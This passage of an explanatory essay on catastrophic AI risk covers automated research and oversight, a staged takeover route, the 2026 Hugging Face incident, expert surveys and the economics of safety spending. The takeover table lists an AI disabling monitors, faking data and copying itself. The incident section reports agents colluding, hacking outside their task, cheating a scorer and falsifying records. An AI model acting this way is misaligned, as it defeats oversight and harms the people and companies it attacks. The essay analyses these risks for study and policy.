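People would also see a smaller share of the research. Lermen estimates that 10,000 automated researchers could produce about a trillion tokens a day, while a thousand people reading full time could get through about 100 million words, roughly one ten-thousandth as much. They wouldn't need to read everything, but checking a sample is a poor way to find a rare fault that a system is hiding. AI systems could summarise the rest if people had some way to trust the summaries. Lermen adds that people tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right. Chan and colleagues point out that people who no longer do the research may lose the expertise to recognise a problem.

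A fault in one of today's models usually matters less once the developer has trained a better one, but that changes if the faulty model also prepares the data, code and tests for its successor. Ord worries that a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt every later one. Anthropic describes how people could lose control without any system intending it, as today's rare faults become more frequent and less understood with each generation. Nobody has shown that faults would build up like this, and they could instead become rarer if each model were better than the last at finding them.

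Acceleration also widens the gap between the leading company and its rivals, because a lead of a few months would equal years of progress at today's pace. People might need other AI systems of similar ability to detect or resist a misaligned one, and with a gap that wide, no such systems would exist. Companies would also have more reason not to pause, since one that stopped for three months to check its system would fall much further behind than it would today.

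Catastrophe doesn't require rapid AI progress. Carlsmith thinks that if nearly all of the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways while also driving most economic growth, people would be in a weak position even if the world had reached that point slowly.

### One route from a faulty system to loss of control

Lermen describes one way a failure could become irreversible. It starts when a company's safety methods produce a system that only appears to follow its developers' wishes. Better tests, or a delay before the system takes over more of the research, could stop the process at that point.

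| What happens next | What could still stop it |
|---|---|
| The system disables its monitors and gives researchers false data | Shutting down the data centre, if the system can't block the shutdown |
| It obtains money, rents computers elsewhere and copies itself onto them | Shutting down several large data centres |
| It infiltrates other AI companies and slows their work | Coordinated action to disable data centres and cut their power |
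| It gains robots to maintain its machines and attacks the people who could stop it | Nothing realistic |

Each step makes the system harder and more disruptive to stop. At first, the company can stop it alone and lose only some research time. By the third row, governments might have to cut power to much of the computing industry, based on evidence that the system is trying to hide.

Lermen says that AI systems have already done the first two things in isolation, including copying themselves to other servers in controlled tests. It would be much harder for one system to do them in sequence, without anyone noticing, while people tried to prevent it. The last row also needs robotics that doesn't exist yet. Carlsmith adds that more computing power may be hard to get, that factories and laboratories are difficult to hide, and that a system good at hacking would face defences that had also improved.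 The sketch shows that such a route is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

### Why loss of control need not mean extinction

Humanity could lose power to AI without going extinct. Chimpanzees still exist, but they have almost no influence over what happens to the world. Carlsmith uses the comparison to show that humanity could lose power without any single AI system ruling the world, since no single human rules over the chimpanzees. AI systems might gain most of their power peacefully, by supplying goods and services that people want. People might even share power with systems they could no longer remove, though Carlsmith doubts that such an arrangement would be stable.

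For people to die out, the systems would need a reason to kill them, or at least no reason to keep them alive. Even without hatred, the systems might kill people who threatened their plans or competed with them for resources, or they might ruin the food, water or air that people need. The harm would also have to reach everyone, including small and isolated groups. As long as power stations and chip factories need human workers, a system that killed everyone would soon stop running. A system with long-term goals would therefore have a reason to wait until machines could do that work.

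Carlsmith gives a 95 percent chance that a permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe even if people survived. He argues against the more hopeful view that very intelligent systems would discover what is good and act on it. If a program were built to lose at chess, making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but it wouldn't start trying to win. He accepts that people might one day be right to share power with AI systems, provided they chose to.

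### Biological attack and seizure of power

AI could also contribute to a catastrophe while doing what its users asked. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but only the virus spreads by itself. The danger would be greater if AI that could help an attacker arrived before good safeguards against misuse. But an attack could kill an enormous number of people without causing extinction, because it might never reach some isolated groups.

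Seizure of power is a different danger, because those who seized it would want people left to rule. Chan and colleagues argue that checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre everyone else. An intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who saw this coming might threaten or attack first. Within a country, people with secret access to the best systems could use them to manipulate officials. A seizure of power would be an existential catastrophe only if the new rulers could keep their power permanently.

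Carlsmith leaves both routes out of his estimate, so the total risk from AI is higher than his figure for misaligned systems. Alignment work also does less to guard against these routes, because a perfectly obedient army of AI systems would not be misaligned in Carlsmith's sense but would be ideal for carrying out a coup. Some precautions against one danger could increase another. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with the power to slow AI research could use that power to hold back every company except one it favoured.

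### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. It meant the agents to work in isolation, and accidentally gave some of them impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They began working together to cheat, and about 700 helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI didn't know its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

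The agents already knew how to produce the answers to their tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had got the answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained false records of an agent's actions, all on a small scale. The *Brief independent investigation* also describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

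Because nobody set up the test to produce this behaviour, it is good evidence that agents can go far beyond their task, cooperate without permission and falsify records, and that a leading company can fail to notice.

It is much weaker evidence that they had lasting goals of their own. Most of what they did served the narrow aim of passing a test, and they didn't try to disempower anyone. Whenever they explained why they wanted to alter their records, the reason they gave was to fool the scorer, never to fool people, and they seemed uninterested in hiding their reasoning.

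The investigation also had limits. The three investigators, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at the events of 7 to 13 July. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They couldn't establish why training had produced agents that behaved this way. Researchers would need to rerun the models and search the training data to find out, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

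Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She thinks that within six months, agents will probably be capable of running a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that they could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take control of its research. But she concedes that the agents in July weren't trying very hard to be secretive or to pursue a long-term plan.

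A commenter on Cotra's post suggests a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to finish their tasks and hiding information helped. This fits most of the evidence, but it isn't entirely reassuring, since Carlsmith's argument is also about systems that do harmful things to achieve some other goal. The agents differ from the systems he describes in how far ahead they plan. An agent trying only to pass this week's test would gain little from controlling a company next year. The agents that sacrificed their own chances for the group were acting for more than their own tasks, but only for a few days and only to help other agents cheat.

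### Would AI systems seek that much power?

Part of the case that AI would seek power is mathematical. Turner and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021) that, in certain simplified environments, the best strategy for most goals is to keep many options open. Thorstad, the critic of the singularity hypothesis, argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that such results are not enough to support the argument for catastrophe. Power may be useful for many goals without real systems pursuing it, and a system could pursue some power without seeking enough to disempower humanity.

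He is right that there is a gap. A video-game character that avoids being killed keeps its options open, but it is no threat. A theorem about most possible goals is also weak evidence about the goals AI systems actually acquire, because developers don't choose those goals at random.

Carlsmith tries not to rely on formal models of this kind, so Thorstad's criticism doesn't refute his argument, but it shows how much depends on evidence about real systems. The Hugging Face agents provide some evidence that capable systems will take unauthorised control of computers when doing so helps with a task. We don't know how far they would go with larger goals, more time and better chances of success.

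### Could defences keep up?

A misaligned system would also face better defences. Carlsmith expects people to use AI to detect and resist dangerous systems, and to learn from accidents, as several countries did when they cut back nuclear power. He thinks people could contain and correct even quite harmful failures, but that very rapid progress would leave less time to do so.

If AI sped up attack and defence equally, the balance between them might not change. Chan and colleagues think this is most plausible in digital fields such as computer security, where both sides can work at the speed of AI. It is less plausible in biology, because AI can speed up vaccine design much more than manufacture and delivery. Lermen adds that people can rely on AI systems to watch other AI systems only if the watchers are trustworthy.

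Even in computer security, defenders have to wait for people to fix software. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of one defensive project, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, faster than people could fix them. An attacker can use each flaw until someone installs a fix.

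## How likely do experts and forecasters think such a catastrophe is?

Carlsmith's estimates, 5 percent at first and later more than 10, are one person's judgement. Several organisations have asked larger groups, and the typical answers run from less than half a percent to 10 percent. The answers differ partly because the groups disagree and partly because they were asked different questions. Some questions were about extinction alone, some also included a permanent loss of human power, and others were about an intelligence explosion, which people might survive or even benefit from.

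### What AI researchers answered

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the October 2023 round. The researchers wrote to every author they could reach from six leading venues, and 2,778 people (15 percent) answered. Each respondent got one of three versions of a question about extinction, plus a general question about the long-run effect of AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people. The means in this table come from the group's summary, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

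| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI advances cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"? | 1,321 | 5 percent | 16.2 percent | 47 percent |
| Will people's inability to control advanced AI cause this? | 661 | 10 percent | 19.4 percent | 51 percent |
| Will AI advances cause this within 100 years? | 655 | 5 percent | 14.4 percent | 41 percent |
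| Will the long-run effect be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | 2,704 | 5 percent | 9 percent | 38 percent |

The first two rows are inconsistent. Losing control is only one way that AI could cause such a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet the people asked about it gave higher answers. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to picture. The question's format also matters a lot. In the last row, respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and the mean for the worst one was only 9 percent.

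None of the rows measures extinction alone. AI Impacts says in its methods *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that the share may be low, since some of them described other disasters in their comments. It is therefore wrong for a headline to report these answers as "the risk of extinction".

AI Impacts published the next round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, although the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, got replies from 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 of those replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the first question in the table, the median was now 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. Across all three versions, 51 percent of respondents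 gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

Opinion changed much less than the doubling of the median suggests. The mean rose by only two percentage points. People like round numbers, so many answer exactly 5 or 10 percent. In 2023, slightly under half of those asked the first question gave 10 percent or more, so a small rise in that share was enough to move the median from 5 to 10 percent.

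The new figures also predate Anthropic's release of the coding agent that now writes most of its code. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences it draws respondents from.

### Did worried people answer more often?

Nine in ten invitations went unanswered, so the results could mislead if worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and not mentioning risk in the invitation. The best evidence that it succeeded comes from respondents who had given the social effects of such machines little or no thought before the 2023 survey. Their median was also 5 percent, so committed campaigners can't be the reason for the overall median. This makes a large bias less likely, though the views of those who didn't reply remain unknown.

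Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects instead to how the survey frames its questions about extinction. An open question does get different answers. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about disinformation, which seems much more likely.

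The researchers agreed more about safety research than about slowing down. In the December 2024 answers, 72 percent wanted society to give safety research more priority. Asked what would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose faster AI progress and another 34 percent chose slower progress. Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. However, the two surveys may not have reached similar people.

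### Do most researchers expect an intelligence explosion?

The 2023 AI Impacts survey gave 299 people an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years. It asked them how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes a stronger claim than the survey's figures support when it says that 53 percent of respondents thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50 percent likely.

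| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100 percent) | 9 percent |
| Likely (61–80 percent) | 20 percent |
| About even chance (41–60 percent) | 24 percent |
| Unlikely (21–40 percent) | 24 percent |
| Quite unlikely (0–20 percent) | 23 percent |

The top three rows add up to 53 percent, but someone who chose "about even chance" may have meant 45 percent, so the share who put the chance at 50 percent or more could be anywhere from 29 to 53 percent. Respondents were also judging an argument that begins with "if", so they could accept it and still doubt that AI systems will ever do nearly all research.

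Other respondents were asked to assume that AI able to outdo people at every task already existed, and to estimate what would happen within two and thirty years. Their median chance of a dramatic speed-up in technological progress, for example tenfold, was 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty. For machines vastly better than people at every profession, the medians were 10 and 60 percent. The argument for catastrophe depends on the acceleration outrunning safety work, so the two-year figures, which are fairly low, matter more. Grace and colleagues found almost the same medians in 2016, 2022 and 2023, which is odd given how much AI changed in between. Either the researchers saw nothing in those years that was relevant to the question, or they were giving a general impression that evidence doesn't much affect.

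### What researchers say when interviewed

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would speed up all the other dangers. In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves in this way.

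The four-fifths share doesn't describe AI researchers in general, because Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers using terms such as "intelligence explosion", and others through personal contacts and recommendations. They did look for people who disagreed with each other, and they don't claim to have found a consensus.

The main split was between company and university researchers. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with groundbreaking ideas, partly because even people often can't recognise such an idea in advance.

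Both sides gave reasons for the split that have little to do with evidence. Academics said that raising the subject can make a colleague look like a crackpot. Sceptics pointed out that companies have to impress investors, and company researchers acknowledged that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. But the company researchers also said they had seen earlier predictions of insurmountable obstacles fail, and progress on software tasks has since supported their view. In four interviews, people expected agents to progress from tasks that take one or two hours to ones that take forty or more, and the best measured time horizon had reached about 17 hours by April 2026. This progress doesn't resolve the student's doubt about ideas.

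### Why trained forecasters gave lower numbers

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most of them finished in the top 2 percent in at least one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 88 superforecasters how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. It put the same question to 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risk and to 15 people who study existential risk in general. Grace and colleagues report the results.

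| Group | Median | 95 percent confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38 percent | 0.10 to 0.75 percent |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2 percent | 1.00 to 4.03 percent |
| AI experts | 3 percent | 0.49 to 10.00 percent |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75 percent | 1.9 to 14.0 percent |

The intervals show how much each median might have changed if the institute had asked other people of the same kind. They don't measure how uncertain extinction itself is. There were so few AI experts that their interval slightly overlaps the superforecasters'. The true gap could therefore be much smaller than the eightfold difference between the medians, or larger.

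Knowing more about AI can't be the whole explanation, because specialists in nuclear weapons and disease also gave much higher answers than the superforecasters. Another possible explanation is that people who already worry about catastrophe are more likely to make a career of studying it. The superforecasters may have the opposite bias. They earned their reputation mostly on questions about the next few months or years, where expecting little change is usually right, and that habit could lead them to underestimate how much a new technology will change over a century.

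Forecasters are also used to thinking in very small probabilities, which can greatly affect their estimates. In a related experiment, the same researchers asked college graduates about extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the ordinary way. AI Impacts replies that someone who meant one in a million would write 0 or 1 percent, not 5, and that nobody seems to have replicated the result. The reply is reasonable, but the experiment is still a reason not to rely on any single question format.

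The gap between the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and the AI researchers' 10 percent is partly due to the wording of the questions. The researchers' question included disempowerment and had no deadline, and both differences should raise the answer.

### The newer panel and recent forecasts

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly asks experts, superforecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI that can be checked later. In late spring 2026 it asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. That threshold is far below extinction, and the answers can't be combined with the tournament's. Bloomberg considers the panel the best forecasting effort it knows of. The article concludes that AI will "probably not"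 kill everyone, but that the odds are still worryingly high.

Such results are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts gave a 23 percent chance to a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It later corrected the wording, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. The experts had been predicting what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best, which is different from the probability of that scenario. If every expert were certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose it, none would think a majority would.

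Short-term forecasts of AI progress have done reasonably well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews predictions registered for 2025. The combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on companies' revenue and too high on public attention. Longer-term forecasts are less stable. In 2022, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2060. A year later the date was 2047, and in the latest survey it was 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date in the latest survey was 2098. Such different answers to two similar questions suggest that many respondents don't have a settled view.

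### Individual warnings in 2026

In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to advance gradually and be made safe, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" that people would very soon lose control of AI, catastrophically and irreversibly. He warned that most people could die, and said he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports this and quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that a 10 percent risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". An Anthropic safety researcher had just put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

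Christiano's statement is notable because he had expected things to go better. But he said "meaningful" without giving a number, and he was describing loss of control, which is not the same as extinction. His change of mind is a good reason to look at the evidence behind it.

The non-profit Palisade Research has also filmed interviews with current and former staff of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50 percent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10 percent or more. Palisade says the sample isn't representative, because it approached people through its own contacts and safety staff are overrepresented. The interviews show that some well-informed people are very worried, but an average of their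 estimates would reflect Palisade's contacts more than the actual risk.

### How to use these numbers

Such estimates depend on what counts as a catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study from June 2026 in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause catastrophe by 2030. The study's definition included any harm costing more than 100 billion dollars, which would cover a single hurricane as costly as Katrina.

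The estimate also depends on whether it is a median or a mean. If nine people put a risk at 1 percent and the tenth person puts it at 91 percent, the median is 1 percent and the mean is 10 percent. Someone who thinks each of the ten is equally likely to be right should use the mean, though a few careless answers can distort it. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median is 10 percent and the mean is 18 percent.

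No forecaster has a track record on human extinction, and none will have one soon. If the risk of extinction between 2022 and 2100 were 10 percent, spread evenly over the period, the chance of getting through the first ten years safely would still be about 99 percent. Ten safe years would therefore barely help anyone judge whether 10 percent or 0.38 percent was the better estimate. A forecaster's accuracy on next year's benchmark scores is also only weak evidence of accuracy on extinction.

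A forecast also depends on how the forecaster expects people to respond. Someone may say 1 percent because they expect governments and companies to spend heavily on safety, so the low number would not justify cutting that spending. The MIT study is unusual because its experts estimated each risk again on the assumption that people took cost-effective precautions. The number of risks above 10 percent fell from 18 to five. An estimate of how much precautions would reduce the risk is still opinion, but it is more useful to a donor than the size of the risk alone.

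A decision-maker can check whether a plan is worth funding at both 0.4 percent and 10 percent. If it is, they can fund it without first settling the dispute between the experts and the superforecasters. If it is worth funding only at 10 percent, the case for it depends on a probability that no survey can establish with any confidence.

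## How much is it worth paying to reduce the risk, for the sake of people alive now?

Whether a plan is worth funding at a given level of risk depends on what it costs, how much of the risk it removes, and how much people will pay to avoid an early death. Governments already estimate that last amount when they decide whether to rebuild a dangerous junction or tighten a pollution limit.

### The value of a statistical life

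Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure measures what people would pay to remove small risks, not what a person is worth or what anyone would pay to escape certain death.

Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that researchers estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people, or by looking at what people pay for smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

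In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the same method to AI. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 5 percent of GDP. Removing the whole risk would be worth at most this much, and removing a tenth of it would be worth a tenth as much.

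The calculation scales up a price for tiny risks to cover a risk a hundred times larger, and many people couldn't afford $100,000. It also counts only deaths, so it leaves out the harm of a takeover that left everyone alive but powerless.

### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones points out that the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, largely because people cut back their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If AI is at least as dangerous, giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce the risk might seem reasonable.

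Jones himself says that the analogy has many limits. The pandemic was fairly short, and there is little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount. An earlier paper he co-wrote estimated that Americans would have given up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. People also knew that staying at home would reduce infections, whereas nobody knows how much AI risk a given sum would remove.

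The risk estimate is uncertain too. Jones assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction over the next decade or so. That looks conservative compared with the 5 percent median he cites from AI researchers, though their estimates also covered outcomes other than extinction.

### How Jones's model works

In his model, society decides what share of GDP to spend on safety each year until the danger arrives, which in the main case is ten years away. Whatever it spends, it can't consume. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or people live out their normal lives. The chance of extinction depends on past spending:

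risk left = unavoidable risk + avoidable risk × (1 − ξ)^G

G is total spending measured in years of GDP, and ξ (xi) is the share of the remaining avoidable risk that each year's GDP would remove. In the main case, half of the 1 percent risk is avoidable and ξ is one half. Spending one year's GDP therefore cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and spending a second cuts it to 0.625 percent.

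Jones reports that the best choice in this case is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. He then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the main case | Best spending, according to Jones (share of GDP each year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 percent |
| Risk is 0.5 percent, not 1 percent | 8.3 percent |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9 percent |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the avoidable risk | 7.2 percent |
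| A year's GDP removes 80 percent of the avoidable risk | 12.5 percent |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 percent |

The best budget can shrink as spending becomes more effective, because a smaller sum is then enough. But if spending achieves little, much of the money is better spent elsewhere.

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the avoidable share from none to all, ξ from 0 to 0.99, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was best in 65 percent of the simulations. Spending nothing was best in 33 percent, because the risk was small, spending was ineffective, or both. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent, spending nothing was best in 13 percent.

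### Do the recommended sums pass their own test?

These recommendations seem too large even on Jones's own assumptions. In the main case, spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 a person and lower the risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $25,000. The model's recommended spending is more than one and a half years' GDP, or about $134,000 a person, for a reduction worth $33,000.

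The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model includes ten years of spending when it calculates the reduction in risk, but it values a life in years of consumption and in effect counts only one year of lost consumption as the cost. If the cost covers all ten years, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero, and the 65 percent from the simulations is probably also much too high.

The mismatch doesn't affect the simpler calculation that removing a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 a person, and we can test any budget against that figure. For example, spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs about $8,500 a person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points.

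| Risk without the spending | Share of the risk it removes | Value per person | Worth $8,500? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 50 percent | $5,000 | No |
| 1 percent | 3 percent | $3,000 | No |
| 1 percent | 10 percent | $10,000 | Yes |
| 5 percent | 3 percent | $15,000 | Yes |

The second row is close to what Jones's main case implies for a budget of this size. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it straightforward to justify a smaller budget of $100 billion a year, about a third of 1 percent of GDP. That comes to about $3,000 a person over ten years. To be worth that much, the spending would have to remove about 3 percent of a 1 percent risk, but his formula implies that it would remove just over 1 percent of that risk. However, the formula treats the first billion dollars as hardly more useful than the hundredth. If a few cheap precautions would achieve much of the possible reduction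 in risk, a modest budget could be well worth it even where an enormous one isn't.

### A cost-benefit test for a smaller budget

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a set of measures to reduce the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI is worth the price. They expect the measures to cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume the measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over that decade.

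Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so the measures would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, this benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years, because the benefit comes later than the cost, reduces this to $646 billion, still well above $400 billion. Around 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans who were alive in 2025, so the measures pass the test even if we count only the benefits to them.

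Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose a low value of life and a high discount rate, but their estimate that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. They support it by imagining many versions of the coming decade that fit the evidence, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

Most of the money is for pandemics, and at most $10 billion is for AI, so the whole list could succeed without the AI part being worthwhile. But on the same valuation, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Even if the risk from AI this decade is only 0.1 percent, the money would need to remove only about a sixty-fifth of that risk.

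The case for spending billions is therefore much stronger than the case for spending a percent or more of GDP. It would be stronger still if several countries shared the cost. Shulman and Thornley describe a $1 trillion project that also lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could find it worthwhile because all their citizens would be safer.

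### How much risk would faster growth justify?

All of these calculations treat AI purely as a danger. Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for AI's benefits. In his first example, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. People can switch it off at any time and keep the living standard they have reached.

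Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. A 1 percent yearly risk of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so it makes sense to start. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the loss would be 12 percent and it would be best never to start. As people get richer, they value life more highly compared with consumption. At a 1 percent risk, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year.

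How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich but accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have accepted a 4 percent risk.

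The difference is so large because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, Jones's formula for wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. An average American today scores 6, and infinite wealth would raise the score only to 7.

In a second version, society decides once whether to accept AI and its risk.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk for 10 percent growth | For infinite consumption at once | For 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
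|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent |

If γ is 2 or 3, longer lives justify far more risk than infinite wealth does. In this model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. At Jones's discount rate, that alone makes the future worth a third more, which is enough to justify a one-in-four chance of losing it. A person loses the same life whether cancer or AI kills them, so the model adds the two risks together.

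Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) adds that possibility, along with ordinary growth of 2 percent a year when the AI is off. In one case, ordinary growth shortens the best period for using the AI from 37 years to 15, because people no longer need AI to get richer. A six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth helps in some cases and does harm in others, because it also delays the benefits.

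### The cost of waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, bases his argument on the longer lives that superintelligence could bring. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die. The average person has about 40 years left. If a superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, that average would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then give people a higher life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 percent.

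That threshold depends on an extraordinary medical success. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give 33 percent. It also leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer, which Bostrom adds next. If the aim is to maximise the expected years of life of people alive now, the best delay is:

delay = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

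Here p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Roughly, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than the chance that a launch succeeds times the share of people who would die in that year. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 percent, which gives these delays.

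| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1 percent of its level each year | By 10 percent | By 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20 percent | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50 percent | No delay | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80 percent | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense when the risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate rate. Waiting is usually pointless when progress is very slow, because the risk barely falls, while very fast progress makes only a short delay necessary.

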